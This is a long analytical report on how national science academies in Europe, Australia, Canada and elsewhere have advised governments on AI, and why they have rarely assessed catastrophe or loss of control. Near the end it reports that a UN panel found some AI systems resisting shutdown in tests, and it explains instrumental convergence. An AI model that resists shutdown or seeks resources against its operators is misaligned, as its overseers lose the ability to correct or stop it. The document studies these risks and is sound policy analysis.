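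The Commission launched a pilot of RAISE in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, is providing €107 million for it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. In October 2026 RAISE opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026).

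RAISE, a "virtual institute" that pools talent, computing power, data and funding, looks much like the advisors' distributed institute. The European Commission also acknowledged that the mechanism's recommendations had informed its strategy. This is better evidence of influence than the academies have for any of their G7 statements on AI.

The academies were not the only source of the idea, however. The advisors' opinion mentions other groups' existing proposal for a "CERN for AI", and the Commission was already opening its supercomputers to AI start-ups. It might have created something like RAISE without the academies' advice.

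The Commission says RAISE will support basic research to make AI robust, safe and trustworthy. This research could also help with frontier models, but it differs from watching for new threats, which SAPEA had wanted a separate institute to do.

In October 2026, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the publisher Elsevier were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can contribute access to advanced models, computing capacity and software licences, but must show a commitment to science beyond their direct commercial interests. SAPEA had wanted a public centre partly so that scientists would depend less on large technology companies. Donated models will give more scientists access to good tools, but could deepen that dependence if laboratories build their methods around them.

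### AI in emergencies

The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which helps organise European aid after disasters, asked for SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*. According to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, nobody had yet assessed the risks of using AI in crises across the EU. Eight researchers wrote the review, which came out on 11 December 2025.

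Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* found that AI works best on standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods. It can provide early warnings, estimate damage and support decisions. According to ALLEA's summary, *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, AI has more trouble with new or morally complex situations, and people need to stay in control.

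This division is plausible because a flood model can learn from many past floods, and engineers can test its forecasts against what happened. A new virus or an unfamiliar kind of attack offers no such record. AI may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar crises, which is when authorities most need help and are most tempted to depend on it.

Human control is also hard to maintain in an emergency because the people in charge are overloaded. The US Air Force committee had found that people who oversee an automated adviser tend to repeat its mistakes, and time pressure is unlikely to make them more careful. The review's proposals could reduce this problem if authorities act on them early. According to PEASEC, a German research group, they include supervised tests before anyone uses a tool in a real crisis and a common European framework for preparing data. The recommendations also include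 a formal technical assessment of the risks and an inventory.

The request was about AI as a tool for responders. An emergency that AI caused, such as a large automated cyberattack, would raise other questions, including whether responders could still trust their AI tools.

### Three German authors on generative AI

The Leopoldina's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), lists three AI activities in its contents: a research summit, work on what neuroscience can contribute, and the discussion paper on generative AI. In 2021, the academy also published a joint text on digitalisation and democracy with acatech and the Union of the German Academies of Sciences and Humanities.

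The discussion paper *Generative AI* (Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg, 2024) appeared in German in October 2024 and soon afterwards in English. It describes seven problems, ranging from bias to the concentration of power. The paper expresses the views of its three writers and not those of the academy.

Their most detailed argument is about explanations of AI decisions. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, and a second program explains that the applicant is too old and earns too little. If the first system is a complex neural network, the second can only look for plausible reasons afterwards. Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. A bank could even pair a discriminatory system with a program that always finds an acceptable excuse, and outside inspectors could not reliably detect it.

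Simon and colleagues saw this as a serious legal problem because EU data protection law and the AI Act require a degree of transparency that nobody can yet check. The G7 academies made a similar mistake in 2018 when they asked for machine learning that non-specialists could interpret. As a more practical answer, Simon and colleagues recommended using simpler models, such as decision trees, where people have a right to an explanation, as in court, even if the results are less accurate.

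They also identified four ways in which generative AI can deceive people. Users may not know that they are talking to a machine, or they may think it understands them. They may take a fake image for a real one. And when a search engine includes a chatbot, they may not be able to tell whether it has found a piece of information or made it up.

Two of the other problems apply directly to the most capable models. Many products now rely on the same few foundation models, so one model's errors can appear in all of them without anyone noticing the common cause. The authors therefore wanted especially high standards of transparency and quality for these models. They also warned about dependence on the models' owners. When DeepMind released a new version of AlphaFold in May 2024, it restricted free access for public researchers and did not publish the code. Scientists who use donated models through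 RAISE could face the same problem.

The paper concludes that the AI Act and other laws deal with many of these risks poorly or not at all. It calls urgently for new rules but proposes no specific amendments to the Act.

### "Pseudo debates" and the end of humanity

Simon and colleagues told readers not to be distracted by "pseudo debates" about "the end of humanity due to AI", the disappearance of the labour market or conscious chatbots. They reasoned that current AI systems have no understanding or consciousness and only recombine patterns from their training data.

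This argument works against claims that chatbots are conscious, but not against concerns about catastrophe. Whether a system is dangerous depends on what it can do and what people allow it to do. A program that finds a flaw in a power company's network and exploits it does the same damage whether or not it understands electricity. We also can't infer much about AI's abilities from the fact that it is "purely statistical", as its later results in mathematics show.

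The paper's section on control gives some support to the concern its authors dismissed. They wrote that "the loss of control is most severe" when a person cannot change an AI system's decision, for instance because the AI is built into other software. They added that nobody can reliably trace how such a system reached a decision, or reproduce the decision to check it. They were thinking of courts and public offices, not of an AI system that resists its operators, but someone worried about highly capable systems would start from the same facts.

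A better argument for their position, which Adrian Smith of the Royal Society had also made, is that hype can distract people from present harms. In 2024, criminals were already using faked voices to defraud families, and fake material had appeared in election campaigns in Slovakia and the United States. This is a good reason to give such harms priority, but calling the other debate a pseudo debate requires showing that its arguments are wrong, and the paper does not examine any of them.

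The Leopoldina itself has taken loss of control more seriously. Six months before the paper came out, the academy joined the G7 statement that described a growing risk to human control, and in May 2025 it signed another that listed loss of control as a potentially serious risk. France's Académie des sciences also signed the May 2025 statement, although in 2019 it had published the G7 academies' warning about "fantasy narratives" in popular ideas of AI. Neither of the later statements predicts human extinction, so a scientist could agree with both and still think that talk of extinction goes too far. But an academy that has told heads of government that people could lose control of AI is unlikely to regard the whole subject as a distraction.

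## Academy assessments in Australia, Canada and other Commonwealth countries

In Australia and Canada, government offices can seek scientific advice from a council that draws on several academies. These councils have produced three main assessments of AI: an Australian study in 2019, a Canadian one in 2022, and an Australian rapid report in 2023 that took less than two months to write. None of the questions put to the councils mentioned catastrophic risk or loss of control. The 2019 study acknowledged that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, but set the subject aside as too distant.

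### How a commissioned assessment works

The Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) is made up of five national academies, which cover science, the humanities, the social sciences, health and medicine, and technology and engineering. According to ACOLA's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), a project starts when the council and a funder work out what the funder needs. ACOLA then convenes a working group of academy Fellows and other experts to gather and assess the evidence, and sends the draft to peer reviewers. A rapid analysis takes from a few weeks to a few months, and an in-depth study takes six to 12 months. The council rarely recommends specific policies, because it wants to improve how officials use evidence, not to campaign for a position.

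ACOLA considers comments from the sponsor as well as the peer reviewers before it finalises a report, whereas the US academies do not let sponsors comment at that stage. Sponsors' comments help authors correct misunderstandings about what a department needs to know. They also let a department ask for softer wording, and readers cannot tell whether it did. Some of ACOLA's projects are not public, so its published work may not show everything it has told the government about AI.

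### The 2019 study of ethical AI

Australia's Chief Scientist and the National Science and Technology Council, the government's main scientific advisory body, commissioned a broad study of AI. *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy et al., 2019) examined how AI might change different parts of the economy, what ethical and legal frameworks it would need, and what skills and infrastructure Australia lacked.

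Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, and Neil Levy, a philosopher, chaired the group of seven authors. The others included Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist and Intel vice president; the head of IBM's Australian research laboratory; and a burns surgeon. The group drew on about 70 written submissions, mostly from academics but also from Google Australia, the bank Westpac and two law firms. None of the listed submissions was about AI safety or existential risk.

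The first workshop took place in September 2017, and ACOLA announced the results 22 months later, on 29 July 2019, in *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age*. That is almost twice the longest period the council now gives for an in-depth study. Half of this time came after the workshop where the authors combined the submissions.

Most of the report's six key findings concern how Australia could benefit from AI and share the benefits fairly. The report calls for a national strategy, better data infrastructure, more training, and an independent body to bring together government, industry and researchers. According to the report, existing human rights and privacy law could govern much of AI, with changes only where necessary.

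Walsh and colleagues gave two examples of "potentially significant global risks": technological unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh helped lead the campaign to ban such weapons, which may partly explain their prominence. The authors also discussed biased decisions, the loss of privacy, and the danger that a few companies that can afford to use AI on an immense scale would drive out smaller competitors. They left cybersecurity largely to existing government programmes, though they warned that attackers could use AI to write more convincing phishing emails.

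They came closest to analysing loss of control in their discussion of legal liability. The law generally treats an AI system as a tool and holds whoever controls it responsible for any damage. They expected responsibility to become harder to assign as systems made more decisions independently and the idea of a "controller" became "increasingly irrelevant". They suggested New Zealand's accident compensation scheme as a possible model, because it pays injured people without requiring proof of fault. Such a scheme could help someone injured by a driverless car whose behaviour nobody can explain, but it would not help anyone stop a system that had escaped control, and it could not repair a catastrophe.

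### Why the authors left out existential risk

Walsh and colleagues limited the study to narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle a limited kind of problem. They excluded artificial general intelligence because they expected it to take "many decades or even centuries", if anyone succeeded in building it at all. In a short box on the "existential threat", they wrote that most commentators saw some risk from uncontrolled AI far more capable than people. They mentioned one proposal, to design morality into such systems, and then placed the risk "well beyond the timeframe of this report".

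The study had no fixed timeframe, however. It loosely defined the short term as within five years, the medium term as about 10 to 15 years, and the long term as more than 20 years, with no upper limit. Its exclusion of existential risk therefore depended on its forecast for general AI. That forecast was too confident to support the exclusion, since the study's first chapter described scientists as divided on how close general AI was. Given that division, a government has reason to consider what would happen if the earlier dates proved right.

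A related forecast failed within the period the study had called the short term. The study predicted that AI systems would keep their narrow focus "for many years", and gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess and Go but could not translate English into Mandarin or read X-rays. ChatGPT came out three years and four months after the study, and a single general-purpose model can now translate text, interpret images and write software.

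The assessment treated optimistic forecasts less strictly. It said that "huge uncertainty" prevented specific predictions, yet it twice repeated an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could contribute up to US$15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. That forecast depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, both of which the assessment treated as too uncertain to predict.

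ACOLA's report still left out the subject after peer review, although one of its three reviewers, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, had co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ACOLA did not ask its reviewers to endorse the conclusions, so Price may have disagreed with the omission.

### The 2023 rapid report

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the demand for advice more urgent. In February 2023, industry department officials sent their minister, Ed Husic, a briefing marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response", according to Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023). Husic turned to the National Science and Technology Council, which commissioned ACOLA that month.

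The Australian government could commission experts on generative AI through an existing procedure, the Chief Scientist's Rapid Response Information reports, which answer specific questions from ministers. These reports replaced the Australian Academy of Science's Rapid Research Information Forum, which provided quick summaries of research during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The council asked about the opportunities and risks of large language models and multimodal foundation models, which handle images or sound as well as text, over the next two, five and ten years. It also asked for examples of what other advanced economies had done about AI since the release of ChatGPT.

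Genevieve Bell was again a lead author, with Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. They delivered their report in March, according to Australia's Chief Scientist (2023). It was published on 1 June, when the government also released a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. They spent at most 58 days on the report, from 1 February at the earliest to 31 March at the latest, which is less than the 62 or more days between its delivery and publication.

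The table compares the two Australian assessments. The numbers of contributors and reviewers for the rapid report come from Dela Cruz's *Generative AI* (2023), published by the research centre that Burgess and Thomas help to lead.

| | 2019 study | 2023 rapid report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI across the economy and society | Language and multimodal models, and other countries' responses |
| Authors | Seven | Four lead authors |
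| Outside contributions | About 70 written submissions | 24 expert contributors |
| Peer reviewers | Three | Seven |
| Period considered | No fixed limit | Two, five and ten years |
| Time taken | 22 months from first workshop to release | Less than two months to delivery, then at least two more to release |

The rapid report took less time than the earlier study mainly because its question was narrower. It did not have to cover agriculture, mining, schools and the courts, and there was no time for a series of workshops like the one that took 11 months for the earlier study. The rapid report had more than twice as many reviewers, so it did not save time by using fewer. This is encouraging for other academies, though the number of reviewers is little indication of how long each had to read the draft.

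The report also had little evidence to draw on. ChatGPT had been public for no more than four months when the report was finished, so there was almost no research on how it affected schools or workplaces. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March, the same month the report was delivered. A conventional study could have waited for better evidence, but the minister would have had to begin work on AI policy without its findings.

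Husic's description of the task was broader than the written questions. In a speech reported in Brookes's *Govt’s tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, he said the experts would consider the implications of the technology and "how government should respond". The second question was limited to examples from abroad. These give a minister some options, but someone still has to judge which would work in Australia.

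The choice of authors also raises a question about independence. Bell was a member of the National Science and Technology Council, which commissioned the report, as Brookes noted. So was Fiona Wood, the burns surgeon who had helped to write the 2019 study. A country of Australia's size has relatively few specialists with the knowledge and standing for this work, so the same people are likely to both commission reports and write them. The outside reviewers reduced the danger that Bell would tell the council what it already believed, but choosing an author from outside the council would have been easier to defend.

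### How the rapid report's judgements turned out

The first of the report's three periods ended in March 2025. The others run to 2028 and 2033, so only some of its judgements can be checked now.

The rapid report's choice of subject has held up well, since language models and multimodal models are still the basis of the most capable general-purpose AI. The 2019 report had concentrated on systems that each did one job. Dela Cruz also quoted the rapid report's concern about "increasing geopolitical competition and geo-specific regulation", the second phrase meaning rules that differ between regions. The United States tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China in October 2023, and the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024.

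The report also raised concerns that a few large companies, most of them American, controlled the resources needed for generative AI, and it described Australia's capacity in language models as relatively weak. This too remains a reasonable description. The strongest public models still come from American companies, and an Australian hospital or ministry that uses one has to accept whatever changes the developer makes to it.

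ACOLA was less careful about jobs when it welcomed the report's release. In a statement published by the academy of technology and engineering (ATSE), *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), it said that "we know" emerging technologies, including AI, "will create more jobs than any lost". This may prove correct, but nobody could have known it six months after ChatGPT came out. Four years earlier, ACOLA's own experts had listed technological unemployment as a significant global risk and stressed how uncertain the effects on work were.

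The debate about AI risk also changed while the report was waiting for publication. On 30 May 2023, two days before the release, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The report had been finished about two months earlier, so it could not address the statement. Publishing it on delivery would have made it clearer to readers which debate it belonged to.

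Burgess said it was "incredibly gratifying" that the work had helped to inform the government's approach to regulation. The release of the discussion paper on the same day supports this. Although the advice came quickly, Capital Brief reported later in 2023 that the government was still working out how to regulate the technology.

The government could get more from this format by repeating it. The questions were short and tied to definite periods, so experts could answer the same ones every year, and ministers would see which answers had changed. The academies would like more requests for advice, though not necessarily in this format. In its *2026-27 Pre-Budget Submission*, the Australian Academy of Science urged the government to strengthen the National Science and Technology Council and make it easier for ministers to get advice from the learned academies.

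### Canada's study of AI in research

The Council of Canadian Academies works similarly to ACOLA. The Royal Society of Canada and the national academies for engineering and for health sciences founded it. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, asked the council what legal, ethical, social and policy challenges would arise if scientists and engineers used AI to design research and make discoveries. Canada's three main research funding agencies also supported the project.

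The Council of Canadian Academies had launched the work by April 2021 (Lowey, 2021, *Council of Canadian Academies launches federally-supported projects to assess urgent scientific challenges*). Teresa Scassa, a legal scholar, chaired the panel of nine, which met online five times according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The council published the resulting report, *Leaps and Boundaries* (2022), on 10 May 2022. According to a notice in the report, the conclusions are the panel's own.

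More than six months before ChatGPT was released, the panel expected AI to soon play a much bigger role by developing new hypotheses, experiments and engineering design processes "with minimal human involvement". This bold forecast has been more accurate than the Australian one of 2019. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, although laboratory sciences, where someone has to carry out the experiments, have changed less.

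The Council of Canadian Academies' news release *For better or worse* (2022) warns mainly that AI could deepen existing inequities, perpetuate human biases and create new ones. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Who is Responsible for Governing AI for Science and Engineering?* adds that AI might influence which projects receive money and which researchers get jobs, and that opaque systems could make results harder to explain or reproduce. The Royal Society and the European academies published much the same concerns about reproducibility two years later.

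The panel also warned, on economic grounds, that Canada, which had invested mostly in AI research and talent, would lose its advantage without "decisive steps" to build on those strengths (Lowey, 2022, *Use it or lose it, says report on Canada's AI advantage*).

If AI designs experiments with little human involvement, as the panel forecasts, somebody has to decide which experiments it may run and make sure it stays within those limits. In a chemistry laboratory, for instance, a system that can order materials and operate equipment could make something dangerous before anyone has read its plan. The sponsors asked about the challenges of using AI in research, which could include this case, but they did not ask whether people could keep the most capable systems under control in general.

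The council's president, Tijs Creutzberg, has since been listed as a witness for a study of AI by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research. Research funders have also taken up some technical safety work. CIFAR, for example, has publicised a call for proposals from an international initiative on AI alignment.

The Royal Society of Canada contributes to AI advice through the Council of Canadian Academies and the G7 academies. It led the work on the G7 academies' 2025 statement to governments, which listed loss of control as a potentially serious risk. The sponsors of the council's report *Leaps and Boundaries* had not asked about that risk. For the 2026 G7 statements, the Royal Society of Canada (2026) appointed a Canadian expert to lead its work on each of the three subjects, none of which was AI.

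### New Zealand, Singapore, India and South Africa

New Zealand's academy, the Royal Society Te Apārangi, collaborated with ACOLA on the 2019 study. James Maclaurin, a philosopher at the University of Otago, was one of the seven authors, and another New Zealand academic was among the reviewers. Joint work makes sense for a small academy because it could share the cost of a large study and still get material on its own country's laws and industries.

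Singapore is prominent in technical AI safety mainly because of its government. The Singapore Consensus did not come from the country's science academy. In India too, the government has been more visible than the academies. For instance, a minister wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

India's and South Africa's academies take part in the G20 academies' meetings, but neither appears to have published an assessment of AI risk as extensive as the Australian or Canadian ones. The same seems true of most other Commonwealth academies outside Britain. None of the Commonwealth academies discussed here appears to have published a full assessment of catastrophic risk or loss of control.

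### What concerns countries that import AI

The Australian and New Zealand experts raised some problems that American and British academies have less reason to notice, including dependence on foreign technology. Walsh and colleagues warned in 2019 that, without preparation, Australia would rely more on imported AI and expertise "that may not be suitable for the local context". For example, a diagnostic tool trained on patients in Boston may work less well in a remote Australian clinic with different patients and equipment.

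Another was Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about them. A community that has recorded its elders speaking their language may want to decide whether a company can train a speech model on the recordings. Ordinary privacy law is of limited help because it mainly protects individuals, and the language belongs to the whole community. The 2019 report included this principle among the rights that rules on data should respect, and ACOLA commissioned a paper on it from an Australian and a New Zealand scholar. ACOLA also has an agreement with the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies that is intended to bring Indigenous perspectives into the design of its projects.

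Infrastructure was a third concern. The assessment called for data centres and fast, secure connections, especially for rural and remote areas, and said that poor infrastructure would reduce the benefits of AI. Access to computing now matters for safety as well, because researchers who cannot run a large model themselves have to test it through the developer's service, which limits what they can examine.

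Walsh and colleagues also proposed a new intergovernmental organisation to help countries coordinate their AI policies. They suggested Australia or New Zealand as the host because both are small and have good relations with other countries. This was a practical idea because a government without a leading AI developer can refuse to buy a dangerous model but cannot stop a company in another country from training one. It can reduce that risk only by influencing the countries that can.

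## Why academies have said little about catastrophe and loss of control

National science academies have assessed one kind of AI catastrophe at length. The US biosecurity study of 2025 examined whether AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Loss of control has received much less attention. The G7 Science Academies' *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) named it as a potentially serious risk, but no national academy appears to have published a full assessment of it.

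A few publications come closer to these subjects than the rest. The 2019 Australian study has a short box on existential risk, and the 2024 European evidence review has one paragraph under a heading that mentions "existential harms". The closest recent item on the US National Academies' AI page is the April 2026 meeting on securing AI systems, but protecting a system from intruders is a different problem from keeping it under its owners' control.

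Academies differ in who pays them, who chooses their subjects and how they reach agreement, so comparing them is a way to test possible explanations for how little they have said about catastrophe and loss of control.

### The Fellows who asked for more

Some academy members want their institutions to say much more. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity. They wanted the Society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day.

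The mathematicians wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research problems. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explained their reasoning on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Green (2026) wrote in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves.

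This is a good argument about pace but a weaker one about danger, because being able to judge a proof gives no special knowledge of whether people could control the system that produced it.

Green and Jon Keating convened a conference called "Mathematics in the age of AI", which the Society hosted on 29 October. About 300 people attended in London and another 700 online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that a conference was the response the Fellows had in mind. By then another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter. The Society does not appear to have declared an emergency or announced a study of the risk.

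The 42 are about 2 percent of the Society's roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members. But the letter came from mathematicians without significant ties to AI companies, so the small share is weak evidence of what the other Fellows think.

### Sponsors and their questions

Neither the sponsors of the US studies described so far nor the European Commission asked about loss of control. A committee that wrote about it instead of the questions it was given would have exceeded its charge.

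The study of safety-critical machine learning does not fit this explanation well. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also supports work on catastrophic AI risk, yet the committee left the wider debate about AI safety out of its scope. Having a sponsor concerned about catastrophic risk was therefore not enough to get the subject studied.

Neither side appears to have said who narrowed the question. The foundation may have wanted engineering methods that could later help with more capable systems. The National Academies described the study in its preface as an agenda for the research community, which fits this possibility. Academy staff may also have advised that a broader study would lack the evidence the academies require.

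Sponsors cannot be the whole explanation. The Royal Society's Council chooses its own subjects, and the Society still published three substantial documents on AI without examining loss of control at length.

They probably matter more in Washington, where a study may not happen even if nobody opposes it. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney in September 2026 that the academies were "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can use AI safely. Such work usually needs a funder. But the academies also have access to some private money for urgent subjects, which they used for their 2026 paper on cybersecurity. They could have looked for similar support for a short paper on whether operators can reliably stop an AI agent.

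### Government money

An academy that depends on government contracts might avoid subjects that could annoy the government. The US academies had reason to be careful after they lost staff and federal contracts in 2025. A smaller staff can also prepare fewer proposals on any subject.

However, the academies had not studied loss of control before the cuts either, even when the government was openly concerned about it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed evasion of human control among the dangers it used to define the most powerful AI models, but the AI study the academies carried out as a result was about biology.

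Germany's Leopoldina has steadier funding than its American counterpart, but it has not published a full assessment of loss of control either. The American cuts could well delay a future study, but they do not explain why nobody did one earlier.

### The need for agreement

Academy committees try to produce a text that every member can sign, which makes disputed claims hard to publish. Suppose 90 percent of qualified experts accept a claim, and an academy picks ten of them at random. The chance that all ten accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If only 80 percent accept it, the chance falls to about 11 percent. The table also shows the chances for a group of 40, the size of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

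| Experts who accept the claim | Chance that all 10 members accept it | Chance that all 40 members accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 67 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 13 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent | 0.01 percent |

Strong claims about AI catastrophe have much less support than this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. Even at 51 percent, ten of these researchers picked at random would all give that estimate only about once in 800 tries.

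The ten members would find it nearly as hard to agree that the chance is low. Fewer than one draw in 100 would produce a committee whose members all put it below 10 percent. Requiring consensus therefore blocks reassurance as well as alarm, so a committee's silence does not mean its members think AI is safe.

The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and the wording of the questions affected their answers. Researchers asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 percent. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median answer of 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many of the answers were probably rough impressions.

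In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found more agreement on a milder claim. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At that rate, all ten members of a randomly chosen committee would agree about 8 percent of the time. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. The sample was small, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

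Real committees differ from random draws because their members talk to one another. If discussion persuaded half of the doubters, support would rise from 90 to 95 percent and the chance of unanimity from 35 to 60 percent. In the New Zealand workshops on coastal ecosystems, experts' views moved closer together after discussion.

AI risk may be a harder case. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and paid them to persuade one another. After months of argument, few had changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. When the institute later checked some of the short-term forecasts, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters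 by more. They had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is some reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence, though a poor forecast about mathematics does not prove that they were wrong about extinction.

Academies also choose committee members to balance views. If one member is a known sceptic and another is known to be worried, at least one of them has to change their mind before they can agree on a strong claim.

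The easiest way for a committee to reach agreement is to word its statements carefully. Nearly every expert could sign a sentence stating that people might lose control of some future AI system. If 99 percent of experts would sign it, a committee of ten drawn at random would be unanimous about nine times in ten. Members could also agree on a description of their disagreement, or publish a dissent.

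The need for consensus explains why an academy's conclusions might be mild, but not why there has been no study. The G7 statements also support this, since all seven academies approved a text that named loss of control.

### Earlier reports on disasters nobody had seen

Academies might reasonably hesitate because the worst fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, although the US National Academy of Sciences has usefully assessed future disasters before.

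In 1979 the White House science office asked the academy whether rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, led a group of nine that compared the climate models of two research teams. The models gave a warming of 2 to 3.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group subtracted 0.5 °C at the lower end and added 1 °C at the upper end, because it was less sure about the effect of high clouds. It estimated a most likely warming of about 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

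Nine scientists could agree on that range, and it was still narrow enough to be useful to a government. It has also held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword to the Charney report that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". The UN panel made much the same point about AI 47 years later.

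In 1975, at the request of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the academy published a study of the worldwide effects of a nuclear war of about 10,000 megatons. The study predicted severe damage to the ozone layer but concluded that the climate would probably stay within its normal variation, although it could not rule out larger changes. The academy's president, Philip Handler, stressed in a covering letter that humanity would probably survive, and critics found the tone too reassuring.

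The academies' earlier assessment of nuclear war had said little about smoke. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight, and other scientists soon predicted a "nuclear winter". The Department of Defense then asked the academies for a new assessment, which they published in 1985. The committee's estimates of the smoke from a major war ranged from about 20 million to 650 million tonnes, a more than thirtyfold difference. The committee still concluded that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone.

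The US academies' 1985 committee could not settle how cold it would get after a nuclear war, but it told the government which uncertainties mattered most and why the earlier reassurance could not be relied on. Scientists have argued about the cooling ever since, and the academies returned to the subject in 2025 after a request from Congress. A report on AI like the 1985 one could be valuable even if it gave no overall probability of catastrophe.

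A committee on AI would find it much harder to justify a numerical range than Charney's group or the nuclear committee did. Charney's group could rely on well-understood physics and decades of measurements. The nuclear committee could break its problem into parts, such as how much fuel a city contains and how much light smoke absorbs, and scientists could study most of them separately. No accepted equations connect an AI system's abilities with the chance that people lose control of it, and developers will change their systems and safeguards in response to what they learn.

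An academy would now have some direct evidence, though. According to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, the UN panel found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, and found no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control. Researchers often design their tests to provoke such behaviour, and resisting a shutdown in a test is much easier than defeating an operator who can cut the power. But an academy could examine how realistic the tests are. Hardly any of this evidence existed when the Royal Society wrote about machine learning in 2017. A lack of evidence is therefore a good explanation for why the early reports said little about these risks, but not for why the 2025 and 2026 reports did.

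The precedents also support the explanation about sponsors. In 1975, 1979 and 1985, an official body asked the academy for an assessment. No government appears to have asked a national academy for a similar assessment of loss of control.

### Who the members are

Academies usually elect people after decades of achievement, so members tend to be older than the people building frontier models. Most also work in fields other than AI. Computer and information science is one of the National Academy of Sciences' 31 disciplinary sections. A chemist or geologist may have had little reason to study AI until recently, and could easily still think of it as the narrow technology it was ten years ago.

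However, age and field are poor predictors of opinion among the best-known people in this debate. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Stephen Hawking was warning about highly capable AI in 2014. Hawking was a physicist in his seventies and a Fellow of the Royal Society. Geoffrey Hinton, another Fellow, is now in his late seventies and is one of the most prominent scientists to share the concern. The academies can also find younger specialists when they want them, since most of the people who wrote the US machine learning study were not academy members.

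Members' backgrounds probably have more effect on which subjects an academy considers urgent. The mathematicians wrote their letter after AI had begun to solve problems in their field. If other scientists react the same way, academies may become more concerned as AI affects more of their members' work. That would be understandable, but it would make academies slow to notice risks.

Industry ties could matter at the same early stage, when a standing board helps set a US study's scope. According to the National Academies, two of the 11 members of the responsible board worked for Microsoft and Nvidia when the machine learning study came out. Nobody has shown that either discouraged work on loss of control.

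It is unclear whether such ties would lead academies to say more or less about catastrophe. A company might prefer academies not to discuss a danger that could lead to regulation. But some AI executives have warned of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, according to Luckhurst, and sceptics suspect them of exaggerating to make their products look powerful.

Excluding everyone with industry ties also excludes useful expertise. Tao supported the mathematicians' letter but could not sign it because of several collaborations with AI companies. This made the letter more independent, but it lost a mathematician who knows the technology unusually well. An academy study could have both independence and expertise by hearing such people as witnesses and keeping them off the committee.

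### Whether other bodies already do the work

Governments can now get advice on loss of control from several other sources. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues covers it, and academies have helped with that report. Besides the Royal Society, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences reviewed the 2026 edition. One of the five parts of Casper and Mindermann's chapter on risk assessment covers methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. An academy with limited staff could sensibly support these efforts and study something else.

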